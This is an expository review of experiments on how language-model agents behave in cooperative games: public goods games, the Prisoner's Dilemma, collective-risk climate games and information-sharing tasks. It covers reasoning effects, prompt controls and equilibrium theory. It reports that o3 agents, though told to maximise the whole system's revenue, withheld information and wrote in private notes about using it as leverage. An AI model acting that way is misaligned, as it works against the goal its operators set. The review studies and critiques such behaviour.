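Cooperation is lower with reasoning in every comparison, but the size of the drop varies a lot. DeepSeek-V3 already mostly defected without reasoning, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always cooperated even with extended thinking on. The Claude comparison best isolates the effect of reasoning, because both conditions use the same model. GPT-4o and o1, which OpenAI released seven months apart, probably differ in more than reasoning.

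Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 into groups of four for ten rounds. Groups of GPT-4o contributed almost every time and earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of o1 contributed about 20% of the time and earned 740. The difference in earnings follows directly from the difference in contributions, because each contribution takes 50 points from the contributor and gives 50 to each of the other three players, a net gain of 100 for the group. Four players can therefore gain at most 4,000 points over ten rounds, and the reported earnings match the contribution rates if they count only gains above the endowments.

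In groups with two copies of each model, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on GPT-4o's contributions. GPT-4o's contribution rate started at 95% and o1's at 20%. As the game went on, GPT-4o contributed less and o1 somewhat more, and the group's overall rate fell below 50%.

In the other early study, higher contributions did not always go with higher earnings. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game adapted from an experiment with people. In each round, an agent first joins one of two groups, then decides how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. The experimenter multiplies each group's contributions by 1.6 and splits them among its members. In one group, members can also use a second allowance of 20 tokens to reward or punish each other. A reward costs one token and gives the recipient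 one, while a punishment costs one and takes three from the recipient. Everyone earns 40 tokens per round if nobody contributes, and 52 if everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes.

| Model | Average contribution | Share of contributions of 5 tokens or fewer | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
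| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |

The bottom five rows are reasoning models, and all contributed less than the four models above them. But only o1-mini's contributions declined until they collapsed, as the argument predicts. At low and medium effort, o3-mini kept giving about 10 tokens whatever happened. o1-preview and high-effort o3-mini swung between cooperation and defection, though each had only one run because of the cost, while the others had five.

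The three o3-mini rows do not fit the claim that reasoning makes models selfish. As the effort setting rose, the agents contributed more but earned less. At high effort, the group earned less than seven pure free-riders would have. Punishment probably explains the low earnings. Each contributed token adds 0.6 tokens to the group's total, so contributions of 12.6 tokens per agent should have left each agent with about 47.5. They earned 10.5 fewer. Rewards only move tokens between agents, but each punishment destroys four tokens, so the shortfall corresponds to between two and three punishments per agent per round. On this estimate, the group lost more tokens to punishment than to free-riding. High-effort o3-mini also had the highest ratio of punishments to rewards of any model in the study.

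### Defecting on instruction

Neither study gave the models a goal. Li and Shirado told the models the payoffs and said that everything else, including which strategy was preferable, was uncertain. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately did not suggest what the agents should aim for. A model in such a test has to choose a goal as well as an action, and reasoning could affect either. In one of Li and Shirado's trials, GPT-4o broke the problem into five steps, the last of which was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although the prompt had not mentioned self-interest. So cooperation may have dropped because the written reasoning introduced a selfish goal, rather than because the model understood the payoffs better.

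Other experimenters do state a goal, usually to maximise one's own points. In a single-round dilemma, defecting is then the correct answer. A model that cooperates has either ignored the instruction or failed to see that cooperating is the dominated action, so a low cooperation rate is evidence that the model follows instructions and reasons well, but only weak evidence about its character.

With that instruction, recent models defect whether or not they reason. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured an average payoff of 0.072 in four single-round dilemmas, on a scale where 0 means that everyone defects and 1 that everyone cooperates. Gemini 3 Flash was among the models that defected almost constantly, even with its reasoning switched off. They speculate that developers now train all their models, including those without reasoning, on text written by reasoning models.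 If so, comparing a current model with and without reasoning would understate how much reasoning has changed both.

Results from repeated games support the argument even less. In Affonso's study, turning on reasoning hardly changed how often two models cooperated. In the same study, GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time and the much smaller GPT-5 Mini only 6%, though this comparison is rough because they faced different partners.

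### Looking past the current round

A strong reasoner in a repeated game should see that defecting now can lose it points later. In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models take these later losses into account. They compared two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with three reasoning models: Qwen3 8B, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and Olmo 3 7B Think. The instruction-tuned models are trained to follow requests and answer without first writing out a long chain of reasoning. All five models are small, and they played the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier (3, 0, 5 and 1).

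The first test measures direct reciprocity, which means treating partners according to how they have treated you. Each model plays 30 rounds against programs whose probability of cooperating depends on the previous round. Two are extortionate, meaning that whenever the model's average score rises above 1 point, the program's score rises by more. The other two are generous and help to sustain mutual cooperation.

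The reasoning models cooperated on average 29 percentage points more with generous programs than with extortionate ones, but the difference ranged from 53 points for Qwen3 to 2 points for Olmo. The instruction-tuned models made no such distinction. Llama even cooperated more often after its partner had exploited it than after both had cooperated, and Affonso found the same pattern in the larger Llama 3.3 70B. Jung and colleagues call this passive compliance and warn that it leaves a model open to exploitation.

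That warning makes sense for partners who can learn, but these programs never change their rules. In a long match against an extortionate program, a player earns the most by cooperating every time, even though the program earns even more. The reasoning models mostly ended up in mutual defection against such programs, where each side earned about 1 point per round. They avoided exploitation but earned fewer points than they could have, as people often do.

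Qwen3's written working shows where its reasoning goes wrong. In it, p is the probability that the partner cooperates, so cooperating earns 3p on average and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1. Defecting earns more for every p, so the model defects. The algebra is right for a single round, but in a repeated game p depends on the model's own earlier moves. Against tit for tat, for example, a player who always defects for 30 rounds earns 5 points once and 1 point 29 times, for a total of 34, while a player who always cooperates earns 90.

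Jung and colleagues then added a sentence to the prompt reminding the model that the best choice for one round may not give the highest total. With this reminder, the gap between Qwen3's cooperation with generous programs and with extortionate ones grew from 53 to 80 points, mainly because it kept cooperating with the generous ones. The reminder did not mention fairness or the partner's welfare, so prompting Qwen3 to take a longer view of its own score was enough to widen the gap. The reminder had little effect on Llama. The researchers tested it only on representative models, so they did not establish that it works for reasoning models in general.

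In the second test, models play a single round with a stranger whose public reputation score, from −5 to +5, reflects past cooperation. Reasoning models cooperated 53 points more with high-reputation strangers than with low-reputation ones, compared with 37 points for instruction-tuned models. Telling models that future partners would see their choice raised cooperation by 12 points among reasoning models and 4 points among instruction-tuned models.

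In the trials that gave no information about the stranger's reputation, the reasoning models cooperated 60% of the time and the instruction-tuned models only 20%, even though defecting gives the higher payoff in a single round. This is the reverse of what Li and Shirado found, and a simple link between reasoning and selfishness can't explain both results.

In the third test, five copies of one model formed a small society. Every pair played ten rounds, and the copies could not recognise partners from earlier matches. The researchers told none, two or all of the copies to remain cooperative and resist retaliating. When two copies had these instructions, the other three cooperated more if they were reasoning models and less if they were instruction-tuned. Adding the long-horizon reminder increased cooperation in the reasoning group and delayed the first defection.

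Jung and colleagues' measurements support a weaker conclusion than their claim that reasoning models put immediate rewards first and cause rapid social collapse. Some small reasoning models calculate one round at a time, but as a group these models responded better to generous partners, reputation and cooperative neighbours.

*The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games* also tests patience, using a public good that returns nothing until the group has invested enough. The study compares Qwen2.5-7B with Llama3-8B. Qwen tended to free-ride and its groups stagnated, while Llama's groups reached the profitable stage. The study attributes the difference to Qwen's stronger reasoning and Llama's "fuzzy altruistic intuitions". But the models come from different developers and differ in many other ways, and neither is a reasoning model in the sense used here. Precise numerical promises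 raised cooperation considerably, while vague slogans helped little, which suggests that uncertainty about what the others would do was part of the problem.

### Withholding help that costs nothing

If models defect because they gain by it, they should help readily when they lose nothing by helping. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tests this. Ten agents, all copies of one model, work for 20 rounds on tasks that each require four pieces of information. The agents begin with different pieces, and a public directory lists who holds what. They can request pieces, send them and submit finished tasks as often as they like, without charge. An agent that sends a piece also keeps it. The prompt tells every agent to maximise the revenue of the whole system and to cooperate with the others.

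The best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it needs, send everything others ask for, and submit as soon as it can. A program that did this completed 204 tasks, which is treated as the maximum. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 79% of that maximum, while o3 reached 17%, less than the 50% reached by the weaker o3-mini.

A low total could mean that agents refused to share pieces or that they were bad at requesting them and submitting tasks. To tell these apart, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time. In one condition, software requested every missing piece from the agents who held it, and the model decided only whether to answer. Low output in this condition presumably means that the model isn't sending pieces. In the other condition, software answered every request truthfully, so low output means that the model isn't requesting the right pieces or isn't submitting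 finished tasks. All figures below are percentages of the ceiling.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated (tests willingness) | Answers automated (tests competence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
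| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 both do badly when no step is automated, but for opposite reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash shares readily but fails at asking and submitting. A group of o3 agents completes nearly everything when answers to their requests are guaranteed, but almost nothing when the agents must rely on each other to send them.

The test isn't perfect, as o3-mini's results show. Its copies answered 95% of requests when they wrote the requests themselves, which a model that was simply unwilling to share would not have done. But when software wrote the requests, output fell from 50% to 17%, although automation should only have made the task easier. Perhaps the software produced more requests than the agents could work through, in which case the middle column also measures how well a model handles a long list.

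The case against o3 is stronger because it answered only 60% of ordinary requests and wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage in 39% of its private notes. It called one piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. An agent that expects others to trade might get more by waiting for an offer, but withholding information conflicts with the instruction to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

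Paying agents $1,000 (a tenth of a task's value) for each piece they sent nearly tripled o3's output, to about 100 tasks, as one would expect if o3 had been protecting its own revenue. But three short instructions spelling out the best policy, with no payment, also raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's. Some of the apparent unwillingness to cooperate may therefore have come from an instruction that named a goal without saying how to reach it.

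Despite its title, the study doesn't show that more capable models cooperate less. Output had a correlation of only 0.16 with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences. With eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so the true relationship could be strong in either direction. o3 did worse than o3-mini, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

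### Strategies for a thousand rounds

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) found that cooperation usually wins among strategies written by newer models. The study covers Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model writes 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, then turns them into programs that choose the moves in matches of 1,000 rounds. One style of prompt uses the language of game theory, another uses a story such as a trade negotiation, and a third has the model criticise and rewrite its first version.

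The programs then compete in a Moran process, a simple model of evolution. A population starts with four agents of each attitude, and in every match an agent plays a strategy drawn at random from those with its attitude. Agents that earn more are more likely to be copied, each copy replaces another agent, and this continues until only one attitude remains. Across 500 runs, the cooperative attitude won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. In the other two, the neutral attitude won slightly more often than the others. The aggressive attitude won between 2% and 27% of runs, less than the one third expected by chance.

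This result follows from the payoffs. With GPT-5.4 Mini's first prompt, two cooperative programs earn 3 points each per round, while two aggressive ones earn about 1 each. When an aggressive program meets a cooperative one, both earn slightly over 1, because the cooperative program soon stops cooperating. In the starting population, a cooperative agent therefore averages about 2.3 points per round and an aggressive one 1.1. This advantage depends on low noise. When 10% of moves were flipped at random, the aggressive attitude won more often in all 12 combinations.

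These results can coexist with findings of constant defection because the experimenter, not the model, chooses each program's attitude, and evolution then selects the programs that score well. A model could defect in every one-round dilemma and still write an excellent cooperative program for 1,000 rounds, and each would be a good response to the task it was given. What Zúñiga Bolívar calls a cooperative bias therefore mostly measures how well each model's cooperative programs do against its aggressive ones.

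Zúñiga Bolívar also notes a conflict with *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), in which newer models produced worse outcomes for their groups. That study uses larger populations and games with many players, such as the public goods game. In such games, a player can't withhold cooperation from one free-rider without also hurting everyone else, so the retaliation that protects a cooperative program in a two-player match works less well.

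The rewritten strategies are the most directly comparable to the 2025 studies, because they also required a model to reconsider its first answer. After self-criticism, the aggressive attitude won more often for all four models, rising from 2% to 23% of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the aggressive strategies had also become less aggressive. The difference in cooperation rate between cooperative and aggressive strategies shrank for all four models, from 56 percentage points to 16 for Claude. Reflection made GPT-4o defect more in Li and Shirado's single-round game, but over 1,000 rounds, where a player needs the partner's cooperation to score well, it brought the aggressive strategies closer to the cooperative ones.

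## Cooperating by default and cooperating in response to incentives

An agent that cooperates in every round may have weighed the stakes, or it may cooperate by default, however much it stands to lose and whoever its partners are. An adaptive agent changes its play when the stakes or the partners change. *Evolutionary dynamics of collective-risk social dilemma game with risk uncertainty* (2026) models this contrast with three kinds of players. Some always cooperate and some always defect. Adaptive players give up some of their payoff to learn how likely a disaster is, and cooperate only if the risk reaches their own threshold.

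Self-play at a single level of risk can't distinguish these agents. At a risk of 90%, six copies of an adaptive agent with a threshold of 50% would cooperate in every round, as would six copies of an agent that always cooperates. Self-play also hides how an agent responds to its partners. Copies of tit for tat never defect against each other, so in those matches they look the same as unconditional cooperators.

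*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, October 2026) therefore varied both the risk and the partners. It covers 3,950 games and five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B. Each is a production model from a different developer, of the kind a company might use to run many agents at once. The versions of Qwen3 and Grok tested do not reason before answering.

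### A target and a lottery

The game is a collective-risk dilemma, which researchers first used with people to study decisions about climate change. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, they choose at the same time to put 0, 2 or 4 units into a pool, which they can't get back, and then see what each player gave. If the pool holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, they all lose it with probability p.

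An equal share of the target is 20 units, or 2 per round. If everyone gives that, each player keeps 20 for certain. If nobody gives anything, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − p, or 40(1 − p) on average. These averages are equal at p = 1/2. Below that, the group earns most on average by giving nothing, and above it by giving exactly the target of 120.

| Each player gives | Pool | Average payoff at p = 0.1 | Average payoff at p = 0.9 |
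|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 36 | 4 |
| 18 | 108 | 19.8 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 120 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 240 | 0 | 0 |

All six players giving nothing is an equilibrium at every p below 1. If the other five give nothing, one player can raise the pool to at most 40, which is short of the target, so giving only reduces what that player might keep.

Reaching the target is an equilibrium only if p is at least 1/2. Suppose five players give 20 each. The sixth can either give 20 and keep 20, or give nothing and keep 40(1 − p) on average, which is no better once p reaches 1/2. Giving an amount in between is worse than giving nothing, because the group still misses the target, and giving more than 20 only reduces what the player keeps. Uneven splits can also be equilibria, as long as they add up to exactly 120 and nobody gives more than 40p. At p = 0.1 that limit is 4 units per player, so six players could raise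 only 24.

The game therefore resembles Stag Hunt when the risk is high. At a risk of 10% it is hardly a dilemma, because the only equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group. A model that gives its full share at that risk looks cooperative but lowers the group's average total from 216 units to 120.

### What the models gave

Each model played ten self-play games at each of eleven risk levels, from 0 to 100%. In every round, each copy received the rules and the full history of contributions in a fresh call, but not the pool's running total. The table shows the average contribution per player, out of 40 units. The best possible average payoff over all eleven levels is 25.5 units.

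| Model | Given at p = 0 | Given at p = 0.1 | Given at p = 0.9 | Games reaching 120 when p > 0 | Average payoff, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 100% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 77% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 5.0 |
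| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | | 25.5 |

Four of the five models gave about as much when there was no risk as when disaster was nearly certain. At zero risk, players keep their savings whether or not the pool reaches 120, so giving is a dominated action that helps nobody. The exception, GPT-5.6 Luna, gave nothing at zero risk and about 20 at every risk from 10% to 100%, so its giving depended on whether there was a risk but not on how large the risk was.

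People seem to respond more to the size of the risk. Huynh and colleagues report that in the original experiment, groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Those players also had another reason to give, because the experimenters spent the money from successful groups on a newspaper advertisement about the climate, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*.

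The models differed greatly in ways the success rates don't capture. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.20 reached the target in every game, but Grok's players kept only 5 units on average. Their pool passed 120 in about the seventh round, and each player then gave another 13 units that the group didn't need. Qwen3's players gave 2 units a round for nine rounds and almost always nothing in the tenth, so their groups fell just short. Every group would have succeeded if each player had repeated its ninth move. At a risk of 90%, Qwen3's players averaged about 2 units, less than the 4 they would have averaged by giving nothing.

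Across all games with the base prompt, Qwen3 skipped the last round 93% of the time, whether or not the group needed its contribution. GPT-5.6 Luna skipped it 2% of the time when the group needed its 2 units, and 53% of the time when the other five players could reach the target without it. Each skip made sense on its own, but the other five players were copies of the same model and could skip for the same reason. Groups that were exactly on pace after nine rounds, with 108 units, reached the target 92% of the time, while groups that were ahead of pace reached it only 27% of the time. GPT-5.6 Luna's more responsive rule therefore did worse in self-play than Gemini's nearly fixed one, and a benchmark that counted successful groups would rank Gemini higher.

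### Partners that follow a script

In another 1,000 games, one model played with five simple programs. Some programs always gave 0, some always 2 and some always 4. Others copied the group's average from the previous round, which in practice meant always giving 2.

The model's best response is to give nothing if all five partners give 0, because it can't reach the target alone, or if all five give 4, because they reach it without the model. If all five give 2, the group reaches the target only if the model gives at least 20 units, so its best response is to give nothing when p is below 1/2 and exactly 20 when p is above 1/2. Huynh and colleagues confirmed this by checking all 59,049 possible sequences of a player's moves over ten rounds.

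The models gave something in every one of the 1,000 games. Their play matched the best response in only 186 games, and in all of those the best response was to give 20. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the models did not know that their partners were programs, so giving in the early rounds could have been a reasonable way to find out what the others would do.

After about six rounds, that reason to give disappears. By then, five partners that always give 4 have contributed 120 units, which is enough to meet the target. If they have always given 0, the pool would nearly always fall short even if everyone gave the maximum in the last four rounds. Giving is then a dominated action, whatever the model believes about its partners. The next table shows the average number of units each model gave per game and how many of those it gave after the outcome was certain.

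| Model | Partners give 0: total | After outcome was certain | Partners give 4: total | After outcome was certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 15.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 12.1 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 11.1 | 32.9 | 16.2 |

Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.6 Luna almost completely stopped giving once it was pointless. They also gave less than their usual 20 when their partners were generous. The title *Cooperation Without Adaptation* is therefore too strong for these three models, which adapted to their partners but not to the risk. For them and Qwen3, the kind of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in how much a model gave, while the risk explained at most 5%, even including its interaction with the kind of partner. The risk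 would have explained half of the variation for a player that always chose the best response.

Qwen3 also responded to its partners, but by giving more when they gave less. It gave 18 units when the others gave their share and 30 when they gave nothing, as if to cover the shortfall, and it kept giving after the shortfall was too large to cover. Grok 4.20 came closest to cooperating purely by default. It opened with 4 in about half of its games and 2 in the rest, then mostly repeated that first move. The opening move explained 74% of the variation in its totals.

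Some of the late giving may be due to poor arithmetic, since a model has to add up the pool from the history. But a small model can evidently do the sum, because Claude Haiku 4.5 usually stopped giving when the pool was full. Poor arithmetic is also a less convincing explanation when five partners have given nothing for six rounds in a row.

### Which objections the controls answer

Giving 20 at every positive risk could simply be cautious. A player who hates the thought of losing everything may prefer 20 units for certain to a 90% chance of 40. Economists measure this attitude with a coefficient γ, where 0 means that a player cares only about the average. A player with coefficient γ prefers the certain 20 if

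γ ≥ 1 − log₂(1/(1 − p)).

At p = 0.1, the risk-aversion coefficient γ must be at least 0.85 to justify contributing. That is strong but not absurd, since at γ = 1, a common textbook assumption, any positive risk is enough. GPT-5.6 Luna's contributions fit a player this risk-averse very well. But risk aversion cannot explain giving at zero risk or after the outcome is certain, so those two tests answer this objection for the other models.

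The wording of the prompt is a more serious problem. The base prompt mentions twice that an equal split comes to 2 units per round. It calls the game a collective-risk social dilemma and the pool a "climate account", and it states that the group "must" reach its target. It never states what the player should want. A model could naturally have read the prompt as an instruction to reach 120.

Huynh and colleagues tested these features separately. Deleting the two hints did not lower any model's average contribution at risks of 10%, 50% and 90%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite still split the target exactly in 97% of cases. Qwen3's average contribution rose from 18 units to 35 and Grok's rose to the full 40, so the hint had limited how much these two models contributed. Without the hints, Qwen3 reached the target every time but earned half as much as before, because it contributed more than was needed.

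A second control replaced the moral and climate language with plain words, such as "a shared account". A third kept the plain words and added that nothing mattered to the player except its own final cash payoff. The table gives average contributions.

| Model | Base prompt, p = 0 | Plain words, p = 0 | Selfish goal, p = 0 | Selfish goal, p = 0.1 | Selfish goal, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
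| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Using plain words in the prompt changed little, but stating the goal nearly eliminated giving at zero risk for Claude and Gemini and greatly reduced it for Qwen3. Much of that giving therefore depended on the base prompt not stating a goal. With the goal stated, Claude and Gemini behaved as GPT-5.6 Luna had under the base prompt, giving nothing at zero risk and a full share at 10%, which again fits a very cautious player. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave little at low risk and its full share at high risk when the goal was stated. Stating the goal hardly changed Grok's contributions, but one rephrasing of the base prompt, with the same rules and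 hints, cut them at positive risk from 35 units to 21.

Another possible explanation is concern for others, which developers perhaps want. Many people would like an assistant that contributes its share of a shared expense without first calculating whether it could avoid contributing as much. When the risk is above 50%, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite does this almost perfectly, and its groups earn the most that any group could. At zero risk, however, giving 20 each halves the group's total from 240 units to 120, so concern for the other players is a reason not to give. A model might still care about the climate outside the game, as the models in the stories of Cobben and colleagues may have cared about the public. But contributions stayed high when the plain wording removed the climate from the prompt, which counts against this explanation.

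The equal split may also be a focal point for six players who can't talk. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (Abou Chakra and Traulsen, 2012) lists several ways to contribute: early, to signal goodwill; at a constant fair rate; or late, to make up for what is missing. The constant rate is the easiest to guess, since 2 is the middle option and the total is exactly 120 if everyone gives 2 every round. A focal point explains how much to give if the group is aiming for the target, but not why it should aim for the target when there is no penalty for missing it.

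The more charitable interpretation remains possible because the experiment lacked two controls. The researchers never removed the hints at zero risk, so the hints may have contributed to the giving there. They also tested only a selfish goal. An instruction to maximise the group's total would require the same choices as the selfish goal, which are to give nothing at 10% risk and 20 units at 90%. If models followed that instruction, their default behaviour would look like a reasonable guess about an unstated goal.

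All six players also start with the same 40 units, which makes a fair share obvious. If they started with unequal amounts, a model would have to work out what a fair share was before contributing it. *Resource heterogeneity* describes games in which people started with 20 to 60 euros, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* examines whether people's sense of fairness is enough to solve this kind of dilemma.

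### Right answers, unchanged play

A model might give the same amount at every risk because it can't work out when giving raises its average payoff. To check, Huynh and colleagues replayed the base prompt at three risk levels and questioned one copy in each group, in separate calls that did not affect the game. All five models answered every question about the rules correctly. In a harder question, the models had to say whether a player earns more on average by giving 2 units every round in a group that reaches the target or by giving nothing in a group that misses it. Giving nothing earns more at p = 0.1, giving 2 units earns more at p = 0.9, and the two are equal at p = 0.5.

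Claude Haiku 4.5 answered correctly every time, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite 99% of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84% of the time. Yet the copies that gave these answers contributed almost the same amount at both ends: 20.2 and 21.4 units for Claude, exactly 20 for Gemini, and 20.0 and 19.6 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Qwen3 always answered that giving nothing pays more, whatever the risk, but kept giving 2 units for nine rounds.

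The question is close to the real decision. If the other five each give 20, the player's own 20 units determine whether the group succeeds, and the two plans are its best options. But the player can't be sure that the others will keep giving, and a cautious player may knowingly choose the plan with the lower average payoff. The question also states the comparison, while the request for a move leaves the model to think of it. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a question may prompt the model to calculate, while a request to act may bring out a habit. They did not ask the question at p = 0, where caution could not explain a mismatch between the model's answer and its move.

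A similar gap appears inside models. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose internal activations can be inspected. In one test, a model plays a two-action game with random payoffs against an opponent that chooses A with a fixed but unknown probability. The researchers estimate that probability from the model's activations just before it acts, using a linear probe, a simple statistical model trained on thousands of other games in which they knew the probability. They then compute the best response to the estimate and compare its payoff with that of the model's own play.

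The best response to the decoded estimate would have earned more in about 95% of games. That figure counts even tiny gains, such as those over a model that gives the better action a 99% chance, so the size of the loss is more informative. Llama closed only 34% of the gap between random and perfect play, and acting on the decoded estimate would have captured 96% of the remaining improvement. Unlike the base prompt of Huynh and colleagues, this prompt states that every player wants to maximise its payoff, so a missing goal can't explain the loss.

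Sobotka and colleagues call the decoded estimate a belief, by which they mean only information that a linear probe can read at the moment of choice, whether or not the model uses it. In this game that information is fairly simple, since a linear predictor that saw only the past moves and payoffs did nearly as well as the probe. Llama may therefore be failing to use a tally of past moves rather than ignoring a sophisticated view of its opponent. The same gap between estimate and choice appeared when the researchers used the estimates that models gave in words. GPT-4 showed it earlier in Battle of the Sexes, where it made correct predictions but did not use them.

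Part of the loss comes from the labels. Llama often chose the best response with a probability above 90% when it was called A, but with a much lower probability when it was called B. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter, not its position in the list. To test whether the decoded estimate affects play, the researchers pushed the activations towards a different belief about the opponent. The models' choices moved in the expected direction in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. Writing the estimate into the prompt changed their choices more, but did not reliably raise their payoffs.

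Newer models do better in the simplest games. GPT-5.4 mini would have received a higher payoff by acting on its own stated estimate in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of games when the researchers added a third action. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before answering, mostly lost the preference for one letter. The payoff comparison did not include these two models, so it does not show whether written reasoning also leads models to act on what they can work out.

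## When play counts as out of equilibrium

An observer has to know what the players could have earned by doing something else to judge whether their play is a mistake. Seeing whether their choices stay the same or change is not enough. Grok 4.20 made a mistake by steadily contributing to a pool that was already full, while a couple who alternate between football and ballet may be playing sensibly.

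Play is out of equilibrium when at least one player could earn more by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Play is unsettled when actions keep changing from round to round. Researchers measure this with the switching rate, the share of rounds in which an agent's action differs from its action in the round before. The switching rate alone doesn't show whether play is in equilibrium. The table separates four cases that are easy to confuse.

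| Play | Example | Equilibrium of each single round? | Equilibrium of the repeated game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | Both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma play A in every round and would do so whatever the other did | No | No |
| Steady | Both play A in every round, but each would switch to B for good if the other ever defected | No | Yes, if future rounds matter enough |
| Unsettled | A couple takes turns in Battle of the Sexes, or two drivers in Snowdrift each shovel at random one third of the time | Yes | Yes |
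| Unsettled | Both players in Harmony switch together between A and B | No | No |

Both Prisoner's Dilemma pairs play AA in every round. They differ only in how each player would have responded to a defection. Always defecting would earn a player 5 points a round instead of 3 against the unconditional cooperator, but 5 points once and then 1 point a round against the partner who retaliates.

Random play is easier to recognise. If a player chooses A with the same probability p in every round, it switches with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than one half. In the Snowdrift equilibrium, where p is 1/3, the switching rate is about 44%. As Lorè and colleagues point out, an agent that switches in nearly every round can't be choosing at random in this way. A single ten-round game is weak evidence, since a player who tosses a fair coin will switch at least eight times out of a possible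 nine in about 2% of games, but the difference is clear over hundreds of games.

### What repetition can sustain

The folk theorem describes which average payoffs an equilibrium of a repeated game can produce. It is called a folk theorem because game theorists knew the result long before anyone published it.

It starts from the payoff that a player can guarantee itself. For each of its own actions, take the lower of the two payoffs that the partner's choice could bring, then pick the action for which that figure is higher. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, A can bring as little as 0 and B as little as 1, so a player can guarantee itself 1 point a round by always playing B. (In Rock-Paper-Scissors a player has to randomise to get its best guarantee, but not in the four games here.)

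No equilibrium can give a player less than its guarantee on average, because the player would then gain by switching to the safe action. By the folk theorem, if the players care enough about future rounds, every achievable set of average payoffs that gives each player more than its guarantee results from some equilibrium.

Such an equilibrium consists of a pattern of play and a threat. If one player departs from the pattern, the other permanently switches to the action that limits the offender to its guaranteed payoff. The offender gains once and then earns less than before for the rest of the game, so a patient player sticks to the pattern. For the threat to work, players must see each other's moves and not know which round is the last.

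Under the theorem, two patient players in the Prisoner's Dilemma could both earn any average from 1 to 3 points in some equilibrium. An experimenter therefore learns little from finding that play is consistent with an equilibrium of the repeated game.

### Switching together between AA and BB

Lorè and colleagues observed pairs of small models switching together between AA and BB, round after round. Whether patient players could sustain this pattern in equilibrium depends on the game. The table compares the pattern's average payoff with the guarantee, and also shows the average payoff for players who alternate between AB and BA.

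| Game | Guarantee | AA and BB in turn | AB and BA in turn | Can AA and BB in turn be an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | Yes, if the game continues with probability 0.71 or more |
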